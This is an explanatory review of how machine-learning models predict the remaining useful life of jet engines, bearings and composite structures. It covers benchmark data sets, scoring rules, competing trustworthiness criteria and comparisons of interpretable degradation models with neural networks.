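# Trustworthiness requirements for AI that monitors and predicts the health of machines and aircraft

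## How machine health is predicted from sensor data

Prognostics and health management (PHM) is the branch of engineering that uses sensor data to judge the condition of a machine, predict when it will fail and plan its maintenance. The machines, which engineers call assets, include jet engines, trains, factory bearings and batteries. Machine learning dominates recent research on prediction, and much of that research has aimed to reduce prediction errors. A maintenance planner also needs to know why a model predicts a failure and how wrong the prediction might be, and needs some reason to think the model will still work with a noisy sensor, an unfamiliar fault or a different engine. Engineers disagree about how to give models these properties, and improving one can weaken another.

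The central quantity is remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of operating cycles left before an asset can no longer do its job. For an aircraft engine, a cycle is usually one flight. An asset rarely breaks when its RUL reaches zero. *Test set RULs* (2008), a question-and-answer page for a prediction contest held that year, explains that a unit "fails" when it reaches one or more limits for safe operation, comparing this to a car tyre worn down to its wear bars.

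RUL predictions matter because they make predictive maintenance possible. Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025) distinguish three maintenance strategies in *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*. In corrective maintenance, mechanics repair a machine after a fault appears. In preventive maintenance, they follow fixed dates that designers typically choose before the machine enters service. These dates can be too late if the operator runs the machine harder than the designers assumed, and if the machine is used more lightly, mechanics discard parts that still have plenty of use left. In predictive maintenance, the date for each machine is based on a forecast of when that machine will fail.

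### One engine, from readings to a hangar slot

Sensors on a turbofan, the type of jet engine on most airliners, record temperatures, pressures, flows and vibration. About 1,000 engine parameters are monitored on a Boeing 787, according to *Deep reinforcement learning for predictive aircraft maintenance using probabilistic Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics* (Lee and Mitici, 2023). The readings contain noise, some sensors duplicate others, and many carry no information about a given fault.

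The first step is feature extraction, which turns raw readings into a smaller set of numbers that change as the engine wears. Operating conditions complicate this, because altitude and throttle setting can change a temperature reading far more than early wear does. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) describes how the winning team in the 2008 contest handled this problem. The team used a clustering algorithm to sort the readings into six operating conditions and kept seven sensors that showed steady trends. It then fitted an exponential curve from healthy to failed for each condition and merged the results into one number per engine, called a health indicator.

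The next step is to detect faults, often with a model trained only on data from healthy engines to reproduce their sensor readings. Engineers track the difference between the model's output and the actual readings. If the difference grows, the engine has moved away from normal behaviour. A low alarm threshold catches faults early but also causes false alarms, which Fink, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Potential, Challenges and Future Directions for Deep Learning* damage a model's credibility.

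Diagnosis identifies the fault and its location. One sensor is rarely enough for this, because different faults affect some of the same sensors. *Modeling Propagation of Gas Path Damage* uses a thermodynamic simulation of the engine to calculate what every sensor should read for each combination of lost airflow and lost efficiency in a given module, such as the compressor. An optimisation routine then searches for the combination that best fits the actual readings. Repeating the search over time shows which direction the damage is moving and how fast.

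Prognosis is the prediction of remaining useful life (RUL). A model can extend the damage trend to the failure limit and count the cycles until then, or it can learn to predict RUL directly from sensor readings without estimating damage.

The last step is scheduling, when planners fit maintenance around the RUL estimate, spare parts, hangar space and the flight timetable. Estimates change from week to week, so a planner who rebooked the hangar after each update would never have a stable schedule. *Alarm-based predictive maintenance scheduling for aircraft engines* describes a framework in which planners update the predictions periodically but start scheduling work only after the trend in those predictions triggers an alarm.

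### Why the learning problem is hard

A model that predicts engine failure would ideally be trained on many run-to-failure histories, which are sensor records of single engines from healthy operation to failure. These histories are scarce for safety-critical machines because operators work hard to prevent failures. Faults are rare, and Fink and colleagues note that operators replace or refurbish components before the end of their life, so nobody finds out how long those components would have lasted. Ramasso and Saxena add that real records often show a fault growing at some level of severity but end before failure. Many machines in service also lack the right sensors, or their owners keep the data private. In aviation, according to Salinas-Camus and colleagues, most of the available data come from normal operation and healthy equipment.

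Labels are also hard to obtain. Training a model to predict RUL requires the true RUL at every time step, and training it to diagnose faults requires the true fault type. Measuring the actual condition of an engine's interior is often too expensive or not feasible. Maintenance reports can supply fault labels, but technicians usually type them as free text, so the wording varies and can be ambiguous.

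Repairs complicate the record further. Many degradation models assume that damage only increases, which is reasonable until a mechanic replaces a worn part and the engine's health improves. The engine's record is then several shorter histories joined together, perhaps none of which ends in failure.

Loads also change, and future loads are unknown. When contestants in 2008 asked which operating settings the test units would go through in their remaining cycles, the organisers replied: "That is unknown. You will have to assume something..." Loads differ between machines too, so a model trained on one engine may do worse on a similar engine that another airline flies on different routes. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any such difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues,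 2025) lists noisy or incomplete data, scarce labels and missing examples of faults among the persistent obstacles to using these models in practice.

All of this makes RUL uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself. For example, two engines of the same type can fly the same routes and still wear out at different times. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge, as when a model's training data include dozens of worn-out compressors but no worn-out fans. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, so in principle it would help a planner to know which kind is larger.

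Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Salinas-Camus and colleagues cite work on classification tasks in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.99, so they rose and fell almost together. They also question what data an engineer should collect to reduce epistemic uncertainty, since some models trained on large data sets still give wide ranges. They prefer to classify uncertainty by its source, which may be the asset's manufacture, its present condition, its future use, the model, or the method that turns the model's output into a remaining useful life (RUL).

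### Three families of model

Salinas-Camus and colleagues sort the models that learn from data into three groups. The first is machine learning, mainly neural networks. The most common model in this group in their survey is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences that carries information forward from earlier readings to later ones. An LSTM usually learns from labelled run-to-failure histories to turn a sequence of sensor readings into a single value for remaining useful life (RUL). It needs additional methods to give a range around that value.

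Stochastic degradation models treat wear as a random process. In a hidden semi-Markov model, for instance, an asset passes through a series of damage states that nobody observes directly and stays in each for a random time. The model estimates the current state from sensor data and gives the remaining useful life (RUL) as a probability distribution.

Bayesian filters revise an estimate each time a new reading arrives. The particle filter, the best-known type in this field, keeps many candidate degradation paths for one engine. It gives more weight to the paths that match the latest readings and extends them to the failure limit to get a spread of possible RULs.

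### The engines that researchers test on

Because there are so few real failures to learn from, most comparisons between these models rely on simulated ones. The most used test set comes from C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), a NASA program that simulates a turbofan in the 90,000-pound thrust class. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues made engines fail by imposing an exponential loss of flow and efficiency on parts of the simulated engine, with a random starting point and rate. They tracked several operating margins, took the smallest at each moment as the engine's health index, and counted the engine as failed when the index reached zero.

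The resulting files are simple. Each row is a snapshot from one cycle, with the engine's number, the cycle count, three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. According to NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025), every engine starts with some normal wear that the user does not know about, runs healthily for a while and then develops a fault. Training records continue to failure. Test records stop some time before it, and the task is to predict how many cycles were left. There are four subsets:

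| Subset | Operating conditions | Fault modes | Training engines | Test engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | One (sea level) | High-pressure compressor wear | 100 | 100 |
| FD002 | Six | High-pressure compressor wear | 260 | 259 |
| FD003 | One (sea level) | High-pressure compressor wear, fan wear | 100 | 100 |
| FD004 | Six | High-pressure compressor wear, fan wear | 249 | 248 |

The FD004 counts come from Ramasso and Saxena; NASA gives the same two numbers swapped. FD001 is the easiest subset and the most popular, used in 55% of the forty publications that Ramasso and Saxena reviewed. Its hundred complete failures are far more than most operators will ever have, and they come from a simplified simulation.

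Physical test sets are much smaller. The main one for bearings comes from PRONOSTIA, a test rig that wears out bearings faster than normal. The set has 6 training histories and 11 test histories, under three operating conditions. For batteries, a popular NASA set contains 34 cells, which experimenters charged and discharged at different temperatures until capacity fell to 70% or 80% of its initial value.

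### Scoring a prediction

The standard measure of accuracy is the root mean square error (RMSE). Let d be the predicted RUL minus the true RUL, so that a negative d means the model expected failure too early and a positive d means too late. For N predictions,

RMSE = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N].

RMSE is expressed in cycles, and squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight. Squaring also removes the sign, so RMSE penalizes a prediction 20 cycles early and one 20 cycles late equally. But the early prediction wastes some of the engine's useful life, while the late one can leave a worn engine in service.

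The 2008 contest therefore used an asymmetric score, now usually called the NASA score. In NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge*, the stated principle is that it is better to predict failure too soon than too late. Each prediction receives a penalty:

- exp(−d/13) − 1 if it is early (d < 0)
- exp(d/10) − 1 if it is late (d > 0)

A perfect prediction scores zero, and the total is the sum over all engines. A prediction 20 cycles early adds exp(20/13) − 1, or about 3.7, to the total, while one 20 cycles late adds exp(2) − 1, or about 6.4. The penalty grows exponentially with the error, so one prediction 50 cycles late adds about 147, more than the combined penalty for twenty predictions that are each 20 cycles late.

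The two measures can rank the same models differently. On the contest's final test set, the sixth-placed entry had a smaller mean squared error than the fourth- and fifth-placed entries, and Ramasso and Saxena conclude that there may be no universal measure of performance. Scoring rules can also influence how teams design their models. The winning team capped its RUL estimates to reduce the risk of a heavy penalty for late predictions, a sensible choice for the contest that gives an airline no new information about its engines.

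Neither number is enough for a planner to decide what to do about one engine. A model that is 20 cycles out on each of ten engines has an RMSE of 20. A model that is exactly right on nine engines and 63 cycles out on the tenth has almost the same RMSE, which does not identify the tenth engine. Errors also vary over an engine's life. When Salinas-Camus and colleagues tested one model from each family on FD001, all three were more accurate in the final cycles, which is good for safety but less useful to someone who has to book a hangar well in advance.

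Suppose a model predicts that an engine has a remaining useful life (RUL) of 60 cycles, and the next free hangar slot is 45 cycles away. Whether to wait for that slot depends on the chance that the engine has fewer than 45 cycles left, and a single predicted value does not give that chance. Mitici, de Pater and colleagues observe in *Dynamic predictive maintenance for multiple components using data-driven probabilistic RUL prognostics* that most studies predict only a single value, which limits their use in planning. For turbofan engines, Lee and Mitici found that planning with a full probability distribution of RUL cut maintenance costs by 29.3% compared with replacing each engine at its mean predicted RUL.

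A distribution helps only if it is roughly right, though, and a low RMSE doesn't guarantee that. In the FD001 test, the particle filter had the lowest RMSE of the three models, at 24.05 cycles, compared with 34.48 for the hidden semi-Markov model and 38.05 for the LSTM. But its 95% intervals, which should contain the true RUL 95% of the time, contained it only 17% of the time.

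## Which properties the competing lists require

A prognostic model with a low error can still mislead a maintenance planner, so researchers have listed other properties that such a model needs. The lists overlap but do not match, and some use the same word for different things.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *A novel concept and assessment method for trustworthiness of prognostics*, made an early proposal that tied trust to performance under uncertainty, which they said evaluations rarely considered. They defined four performance metrics, based a concept of trustworthiness on them, and tried it on an aviation hydraulic pump, using its oil-return flow to track wear. Explanations became a concern as neural networks spread. Nor, Pedapati and Muhammad (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset*, reviewed research from 2015 to 2021 and concluded that the human role, the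 metrics for judging explanations and the handling of uncertainty all needed more work.

Later lists were broader. Zio (2022), in *Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, named interpretability and security as requirements alongside accuracy, and described uncertainty as a challenge that affects all the others. Baraldi and Zio, in the 2024 slide deck *Challenges in RAM&PHM*, defined "trustworthy" in four parts. Fathi, Kleinert and van de Venn, in *Trustworthy Machine Learning Operations for Predictive Maintenance Solutions*, took their list from a general survey of trustworthy AI, while Salinas-Camus and colleagues took theirs from the maintenance literature.

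Generalization to other machines comes up more in work on foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *An Outline of Prognostics and Health Management Large Model* (2024) lists generalization among the field's bottlenecks. *ChatGPT-Like Large-Scale Foundation Models for Prognostics and Health Management* (2023) treats generalization and robustness as separate mathematical properties, but *Survey on Foundation Models for Prognostics and Health Management* (2023) pairs interpretability with robustness alone. Generalization also appears in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of models that combine sensor data with physical knowledge.

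| List | Year | Properties and their meaning | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zio | 2022 | **Interpretability:** transparent, explainable models. **Security:** available, intact and confidential data, with authentication. **Uncertainty:** an estimate with every output | Safety-critical decisions, possible regulation, networked equipment, unknown future use |
| *Survey on Foundation Models for Prognostics and Health Management* | 2023 | **Interpretability:** understandable reasoning behind predictions. **Robustness:** resilience to atypical situations and malicious inputs | Stakeholders' trust, compliance, strict review of production decisions |
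| Baraldi and Zio | 2024 | **Accuracy:** few false or missed alarms, correct diagnoses, RUL close to the truth. **Confidence:** narrow intervals with good coverage. **Consistency with physics:** agreement with physical laws. **Explainability:** visible inner workings or causes of an output | Engineers' disbelief in a model that looks like a "magician" |
| Fathi and colleagues | 2024 | **Robustness:** ability to deal with unseen data. **Generalization:** accurate predictions on unseen data after limited training. **Explainability:** clarity about how the model decides. **Transparency:** disclosure about its lifecycle | Constant changes in production, and model faults that reduce output without a traceable software error |
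| *An Outline of Prognostics and Health Management Large Model* | 2024 | Generalization, interpretation, verification | Progress from custom-built models to general ones |
| Salinas-Camus and colleagues | 2025 | **Uncertainty:** quantified sources, reduced where possible. **Robustness:** high performance across diverse conditions. **Interpretability:** parameters with a physical meaning, explained predictions. **Feasibility:** good performance with a realistic amount of data | Maintenance decisions under risk, departures from the designers' assumptions, law, scarce data |
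| *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* | 2026 | Robustness, generalizability, physical consistency | Harsh and varied industrial conditions |

No list in the table includes all of interpretability, robustness, transferability and uncertainty awareness. Salinas-Camus and colleagues come closest, but they list feasibility instead of transferability and treat a move to new operating conditions as part of robustness.

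### Four questions for one engine model

The differences are easier to see with a single model. Suppose an airline uses one to predict RUL for its turbofans, and each property gives the maintenance department a question to test:

- **Interpretability:** When the predicted RUL drops from 90 cycles to 60 in a week, can an engineer find out which readings caused the drop and which part of the engine to inspect?
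- **Robustness:** How much does the error grow if a temperature sensor starts to drift, or if the fan wears out when every engine in the training data had a worn compressor?
- **Transferability:** How accurate is the model on another airline's engines, which fly hotter routes and have no recorded failures?
- **Uncertainty awareness:** Across many predictions, do the 95% intervals contain the true RUL about 95% of the time?

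A model that does well on one of these questions may do poorly on another. It could give well-calibrated intervals for the airline's own engines but be badly overconfident on another airline's. It could also stay accurate on both fleets even though no one can explain any of its predictions.

### Where robustness ends and transferability begins

The lists differ most in their terms for how a model responds to something absent from its training data. Salinas-Camus and colleagues use "robustness" for nearly all such cases, including sensor noise, missing data, new fault modes and new operating conditions. Their discussion of robustness also covers transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned in one setting for another, and domain adaptation, which trains the model to represent data from the two settings similarly.

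Fathi and colleagues distinguish robustness from generalization, although their short definitions of both refer to unseen data. In their projects, robustness covers detecting failures that are new to the model, and generalization covers changes in working conditions. One project involved two milling machines of the same type that made artificial bone joints of different sizes. Using a separate model for each working condition raised accuracy by up to 25.20%. For the condition with the least data, the team pooled matching records from both machines and reported a gain of up to 60.50%.

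Baraldi and Zio's list includes neither robustness nor generalization. They present domain adaptation as a way to achieve accuracy, with an example from the automatic doors of high-speed trains. A neural network trained on labelled door faults from train A correctly classified 74.6% of cases from train B. Accuracy on train B rose to 93.8% after the researchers added half of train B's data, without labels, and trained the network to extract features that looked the same for both trains.

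Unfamiliar data can also count as a problem of uncertainty. In *An uncertainty-informed framework for trustworthy fault diagnosis in safety-critical applications*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues note that deep networks fail to recognise data unlike their training data, and propose predictive uncertainty as the warning sign. This works only if uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data. Fathi and colleagues report that even calibrated models, whose stated confidence matches their accuracy on familiar data, can show the wrong level of certainty on unfamiliar data. To improve robustness, they therefore built a second model that tracks the first model's certainty over time and flags unusual patterns. On a demonstrator from a manufacturer of pneumatic components, it detected unknown failures with a mean accuracy of 94.35%.

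One can reasonably argue for a single broad category. A new route and a new fault both shift the data distribution, and a planner with a wrong estimate of remaining useful life (RUL) may not care which one caused the error. The PHM Society also treats the two together in a special issue on rotating machines, seeking methods that are both robust and general enough for diverse systems.

Engineers can prepare to move a model to new machines in ways that they cannot prepare for an unknown fault. An airline knows when it is about to use a model on another fleet, and it can collect readings from those engines first, even if none has failed. The method for the train doors depended on this kind of unlabelled data from the new train. An unfamiliar fault may come without warning or examples to learn from, so the model has to handle it without being adapted first, or at least alert someone. A score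 that combines the two abilities could hide the fact that a model works well across airlines but misses an unfamiliar fault such as a worn fan.

Robustness can usefully be limited to keeping performance on the same type of asset when data are noisy, incomplete or manipulated, or when a fault is unfamiliar. Transferability then means keeping performance on other assets or under other operating conditions, with little or no new labelled data. The C-MAPSS subsets can test the two properties separately. For a model trained on FD001, FD003 tests robustness because it adds fan wear, a fault the model has not seen. FD002 tests transferability because it keeps the compressor fault but has six operating conditions instead of one. FD004 adds both fan wear and the extra operating conditions, so a poor result there would not show which property the model lacked.

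The boundary is still imperfect, because a change in operating conditions can be as unexpected as a new fault if, for example, an airline opens a desert route without telling the team that maintains the model.

### Different meanings of interpretability

Definitions of interpretability also vary. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) quotes one definition based on whether a person can understand the cause of a decision, and another based on whether a person can consistently predict the model's result. A model might meet only the second definition if, for example, a technician who has used it for years can predict its output without knowing what produces it.

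Salinas-Camus and colleagues add the stricter condition that engineers can relate a model's parameters to something physical. A ranking of the sensors that most influenced a prediction would not meet this condition. In their review they distinguish interpretability from explainability, but in a conference paper from the same year, *Rethinking RUL Prediction*, they use interpretability to cover both. The broader usage groups a model whose damage states an engineer can inspect with a neural network whose explanation is computed afterwards.

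Transparency, as Fathi and colleagues use the term, includes reports on what data a model learned from and how it makes predictions. A manufacturer could document every training record and software version of a neural network and still be unable to explain why the network classified a particular engine as unfit for service.

### Security, physics, feasibility and people

Of the lists in the table, only Zio's has security as a separate item. He includes it because predictive maintenance depends on a network of devices and communication protocols, each of which can fail or let in an intruder. *Survey on Foundation Models for Prognostics and Health Management* places malicious inputs under robustness. That covers a false temperature reading that reaches the model, but not stolen maintenance data or a network outage that stops readings from arriving.

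Consistency with physics differs from the other properties because it may be a way to obtain them. Fink and colleagues present physical knowledge partly as a way to improve generalization and robustness, whereas Baraldi and Zio make physical consistency part of trustworthiness itself. In their example, Baraldi and Zio trained a network to reproduce position signals from pre-flight tests of electro-hydraulic actuators, whose failure can stall an engine, and penalized reconstructions that conflicted with physical knowledge of the actuator. The false alarm rate was 0.50%, compared with 0.62% for an ordinary network, and the missed alarm rate was 0.40%, compared with 0.64%.

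Those gains already count as accuracy, so they do not justify listing physical consistency separately. A better argument is that engineers can check physical consistency early. If a model predicts that a crack will shrink without a repair, an engineer can reject the prediction at once, while it may take months to learn whether an RUL estimate was right. But the check is limited by the available physics, and Zio points out that engineers do not completely understand many degradation processes.

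Feasibility appears only on the list from Salinas-Camus and colleagues. It matters for trust because a model's other good properties may disappear when an operator has few failures to train it on, though it could seem more like a practical constraint, since a model that nobody can train makes no predictions to trust. The review cites a hidden semi-Markov model for composite materials that researchers trained on only eight degradation histories. Feasibility also overlaps with robustness, because both involve noisy and incomplete data. Feasibility concerns gaps in the training records, while robustness concerns gaps in the readings that arrive once the model is in use.

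None of the lists includes human oversight as a separate property, perhaps because it describes the maintenance organisation more than the model. Pashami and colleagues argue that companies can seldom automate the whole chain of maintenance decisions. To repair an offshore wind turbine, for example, someone has to find the parts, arrange transport and a crew, and wait for suitable weather. The model lacks much of this information, so a technically sound prediction can still lead to a bad plan if nobody has the authority or time to question it.

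### Means to a maintenance decision

Most of the reasons given for these properties concern decisions. For Zio, even the accuracy required depends on the decision. Shutting down a system after an alert may require very high accuracy, while other decisions allow engineers to give up some accuracy for another objective, such as explainability. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) similarly justifies uncertainty estimates as a way to help users schedule interventions and downtime.

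Pashami and colleagues argue that a predictive maintenance system's effectiveness depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on what operators do in response. Their position paper does not measure the two effects against each other. Their argument still gives a way to judge explanations, which they say have four uses: locating a problem, understanding its severity, choosing a repair plan and finding the original cause. A list of influential sensors might lead a technician to the compressor without helping a planner decide whether the repair can wait.

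Interpretability could become a legal requirement in itself, as well as a means to other ends. Salinas-Camus and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they interpret as giving people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions that affect them. They suggest that this right could extend to machines whose failure endangers people. The connection is indirect, because a decision to keep an engine in service is about the engine rather than a particular passenger.

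A prediction can have good properties and still go unused. Koubkova, Kerschgens and de Jong, in *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Prognostics and Health Management*, compared the stages of PHM with the maintenance process for a hydrogen-electric aircraft propulsion system. Only the results of diagnosis had an operational route into maintenance. Predictions remained underused because they lacked a path to certification, and because revising an aircraft's maintenance programme can take longer than the decisions the predictions are supposed to inform.

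If the properties are mainly means to an end, how much of each a model needs depends on how it is used. An airline might use RUL predictions only to choose engines for extra inspections. A false alarm would then waste some working hours, and an engine the model missed would still get its regular inspections. If the airline used the same predictions to postpone the regular inspections, an overconfident estimate or an unfamiliar fault could leave a failing engine in service.

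## The case for models whose structure can be read

An engineer can inspect a model more easily if its internal parts represent something in the machine, such as a stage of damage or the efficiency of a compressor. Most neural networks for prognostics have no such parts. They compute an RUL value directly from sensor readings, using many parameters that have no physical meaning individually. One network in *Rethinking RUL Prediction* (Salinas-Camus et al.), trained on turbofan data, has 329,202 parameters.

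Their group, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, argues for models that describe degradation explicitly. The group writes that stochastic degradation models are interpretable "without requiring additional explanation tools", and it attributes their other strengths to the same structure. A model that assumes damage moves in one direction through a few stages has less to learn, so it needs few recorded failures for training. The length of each stage is a random quantity, so every RUL estimate comes with a range. If an engine wears faster than the training engines did, the software can shorten the remaining stages. A network that maps readings to RUL can't be adjusted this way because it has no stages.

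Salinas-Camus and colleagues argue in their journal review that simplifying a neural network, for example by making it smaller, often makes it less accurate. If the network is then no more accurate than a readable model, they write, it may have lost its main advantage.

### Damage states and how long they last

The Delft group's main example is the adaptive hidden semi-Markov model (AHSMM), which adjusts its forecast to each engine. In the model, an engine starts in the healthiest damage state and passes through each of the others in order until it fails, and only the failed state is visible. The engine never moves back to a healthier state, so the model does not allow for repairs.

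For turbofans, the group sorted one sensor's readings into 20 levels. For each damage state, the model stores the probability of each level. The training algorithm, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating which state each training engine was in and adjusting the parameters to fit those estimates. It needs run-to-failure histories but no RUL labels.

A plain hidden Markov model gives an engine the same chance of leaving a state at every cycle, which makes very short stays the most probable. Kontogiannis, Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou (2025), in *Hidden Markov model applications*, give this as the reason for moving to semi-Markov models, which need more computing. The AHSMM uses a Weibull distribution, a standard tool in reliability engineering, for the length of each stay. The probability density of a stay of x cycles is

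f(x) = (α/β) (x/β)^(α−1) exp[−(x/β)^α].

The shape, α, controls whether the chance of leaving rises or falls as the stay goes on. The scale, β, stretches or shortens the whole distribution. The average stay is E = β Γ(1 + 1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

After each reading, the software estimates the current state and counts the cycles the engine has already spent in it. RUL is the rest of the current stay plus every later stay until failure. Each of these lengths has its own distribution, and combining them gives a distribution for the total:

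Pr(RUL) = (1 − p) × [rest of current stay + later stays + 1] + p × [later stays + 1]

Here p is the probability, under the trained Weibull distribution, that the current stay would have ended by now. The plus signs inside the brackets add random lengths by convolution, and the 1 is the single cycle in the failed state. The 95% interval comes from the same distribution.

An engineer can follow most of this on a chart. If the predicted RUL drops from 90 cycles to 60 in a week, the likely cause is a move to the next damage state, and the chart shows when that happened and whether it was early.

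### Adjusting the forecast to one engine

The adaptive part of the model comes in when an engine changes state. Suppose the training engines stayed in one state for 40 cycles on average, and a new engine leaves it after 30. The ratio is 30/40 = 0.75, and the software applies it to the next state. If the training engines spent an average of 24 cycles there, the expected stay for the new engine becomes 24 × 0.75 = 18 cycles. The shape of the Weibull distribution stays the same and only the scale changes:

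new scale = E × ratio / Γ(1 + 1/α)

With a shape of 2, Γ(1.5) is about 0.886, so the scale falls from 24/0.886 ≈ 27.1 to 18/0.886 ≈ 20.3. The predicted remaining useful life (RUL) also falls, and an engineer can trace the change to a stay that ended ten cycles early.

The method assumes that whatever speeds up wear in one state will speed it up by the same proportion in the next. Eleftheroglou, Zarouchas and Benedictus (2020) introduced it for carbon-fibre composites in *An adaptive probabilistic data-driven methodology for prognosis of the fatigue life*. They trained a model on eight specimens under repeated loading and tested it on three that a projectile had also struck. Their version averages the ratios from all the states a specimen has already left.

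Their figures for one specimen show roughly how well the assumption holds. The trained parameters imply average stays of about 29,400, 24,300 and 20,200 seconds in the three states before failure. The struck specimen left each of the first two states after 12,000 seconds, on average 0.45 times the expected stay, so the forecast for the third stay was cut to about 9,100 seconds. That stay lasted about 14,000 seconds. The rescaled forecast was therefore about 4,900 seconds too short, whereas the original would have been about 6,200 seconds too long. The error was only modestly smaller, but it was on the safer side. The test also relied on scaling each specimen's acoustic readings by their eventual maximum, which the team acknowledges nobody knows in real time.

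Eleftheroglou and colleagues expect the assumption to fail if an impact is severe enough to make a structure skip a damage state, or if several unexpected events occur. Eleftheroglou later studied repeated impacts with a different team, Salinas-Camus, Galanopoulos and colleagues. In *Robust Prognostics for Composite Structures Facing Unforeseen Impacts* (2025), they trained an AHSMM on 11 undamaged glass-fibre specimens and tested it on two struck with projectiles. Rescaling reduced the model's RMSE by 55% for the specimen struck twice and by 46% for the one struck three times. However, the RMSE for the latter was still about 27,400 loading cycles, in a life of 44,758. The team also describes the model's intervals as "excessively wide".

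### Forecasts made of curves

The particle filter in the Delft group's journal study represents wear as a curve instead of a series of states. For each training engine, the group fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to one sensor's readings and stored its coefficients. After ten readings from a new engine, the software finds the training histories most similar to them. It adds random noise to the coefficients of those histories' curves to create 150 candidate paths, or particles. The filter then weights the particles against new readings as usual. The forecast runs until the average path reaches the failure threshold.

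An engineer can see which past engines a forecast draws on and can plot the estimated curve over the actual readings. For the test engine with the shortest life, this plot showed estimated wear running ahead of the readings near the end. The coefficients only describe the shape of the curve and do not correspond to physical damage such as a crack or a worn blade.

### The Delft comparisons

The Delft group compared these models with neural networks in two 2025 studies, both on the FD001 subset of C-MAPSS. The group used only complete run-to-failure histories, 64 for training and 16 for testing, so that it knew the true RUL at every cycle.

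In the journal study, the AHSMM, the particle filter and an LSTM all used data from sensor 11 alone, which had the clearest and most consistent trend. In the conference study, the AHSMM still used one sensor, but a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which processes each window of readings both forwards and backwards, used nine.

| Model | Sensors | RMSE with 64 training histories (cycles) | RMSE with two training histories (cycles) | Training time with 64 histories (seconds) |
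|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 38.05 | 59.86 | 8.57 |
| AHSMM | 1 | 34.48 | 38.99 | 1,417.31 |
| Particle filter | 1 | 24.05 | 132.21 | 0.02 |
| BiLSTM | 9 | 33.65 | Not reported | Not reported |

With 64 histories, the AHSMM did about as well as the neural networks. Its RMSE was lower than the LSTM's by less than four cycles and higher than the BiLSTM's by less than one, which are small gaps for a test on 16 engines. The BiLSTM was less consistent, with a standard deviation across engines of 19.29 cycles, compared with 9.34 for the AHSMM.

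The ranking also depends on each model's settings. Changing the AHSMM from seven damage states to nine cut its RMSE to 22.68, lower than any figure in the table, while using five states raised it to 39.05. The particle filter's RMSE rose to 30.08 with 105 particles and to 31.96 with 195. More particles should normally give a better approximation, so the filter's low baseline error may be partly due to chance.

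The results with two histories are the best evidence for the Delft group's argument. The AHSMM's error rose by 13%, the LSTM's by 57% and the particle filter's by 450%, although the AHSMM's 95% intervals contained the true RUL only 62% of the time. The AHSMM's advantage over the particle filter disappears quickly as data accumulate. The filter's error stabilized with four histories, and with nine or more it was consistently more accurate than the AHSMM. The BiLSTM's performance began to drop noticeably below 14 histories. An operator with three or four recorded failures therefore has a good reason to try an AHSMM, but one with twenty would need other reasons. The group does offer some, since the AHSMM also lost the least accuracy when readings were noisy and had the lowest error on engines with an unfamiliar fault.

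A small test on real bearings suggests the same. In *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings*, Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues (2026) trained a plain hidden Markov model on two bearings that had lasted 161 and 158 minutes in an accelerated test, then predicted the RUL of a third, which lasted 123 minutes. The predictions were too short for much of the third bearing's life but became more accurate in the final 40 minutes. They call the performance "adequate but conservative" and place the method at the laboratory stage. They also chose which vibration frequencies to analyse for the third bearing using a recording made near the end of its life, which an operator would not have had.

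The main objection to the Delft comparisons is that a single sensor handicaps neural networks, which are good at combining many. The Delft group says that it restricted the input deliberately, to compare how the models learn from identical data, and that this limits absolute accuracy. The conference study partly answers the objection, because the BiLSTM only matched the AHSMM even with nine sensors, but it tested just one network design on the easiest C-MAPSS subset. The AHSMM also has a weakness here, since it accepts only one input and engineers who want it to use several sensors must first merge them into one indicator.

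The AHSMM took nearly 24 minutes to train, but this matters less than it seems from the table because an airline would train it only occasionally. Once trained, the model makes each prediction in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.39 for the LSTM. All these times are rough because the group had not optimized its code. However, the group kept seven damage states, although nine were more accurate, because nine took too much computing.

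### Rules that name the worn component

An AHSMM state indicates how worn an engine is but not which part is wearing out. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, tried to provide both. They used N-CMAPSS, a newer set of simulated engine failures under recorded flight conditions, and reduced each flight to 13 numbers, each the average reading of one sensor at cruise.

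Their model is a tree of if-then rules. The rules are "fuzzy", which means that a reading can be partly "medium" and partly "high", so the output changes smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold. The tree has four levels:

1. Ten sets of rules, each using three sensors, estimate the efficiency and flow capacity of five components: the fan, two compressors and two turbines. One rule states that if sensor T30 is high, P15 is low and P40 is medium, the high-pressure compressor's efficiency modifier is −0.00186.
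2. Fixed rules convert these estimates into a damage score between 0 and 1 for each component, relative to the degrading engines in the training data.
3. Further rules combine the component scores into one score for each of the engine's two shafts.
4. A final set of rules converts the two shaft scores into RUL.

The tree structure keeps the number of rules manageable. A single fuzzy system with three categories for each of 13 sensors would need 3¹³ (1,594,323) rules, while the tree has 411.

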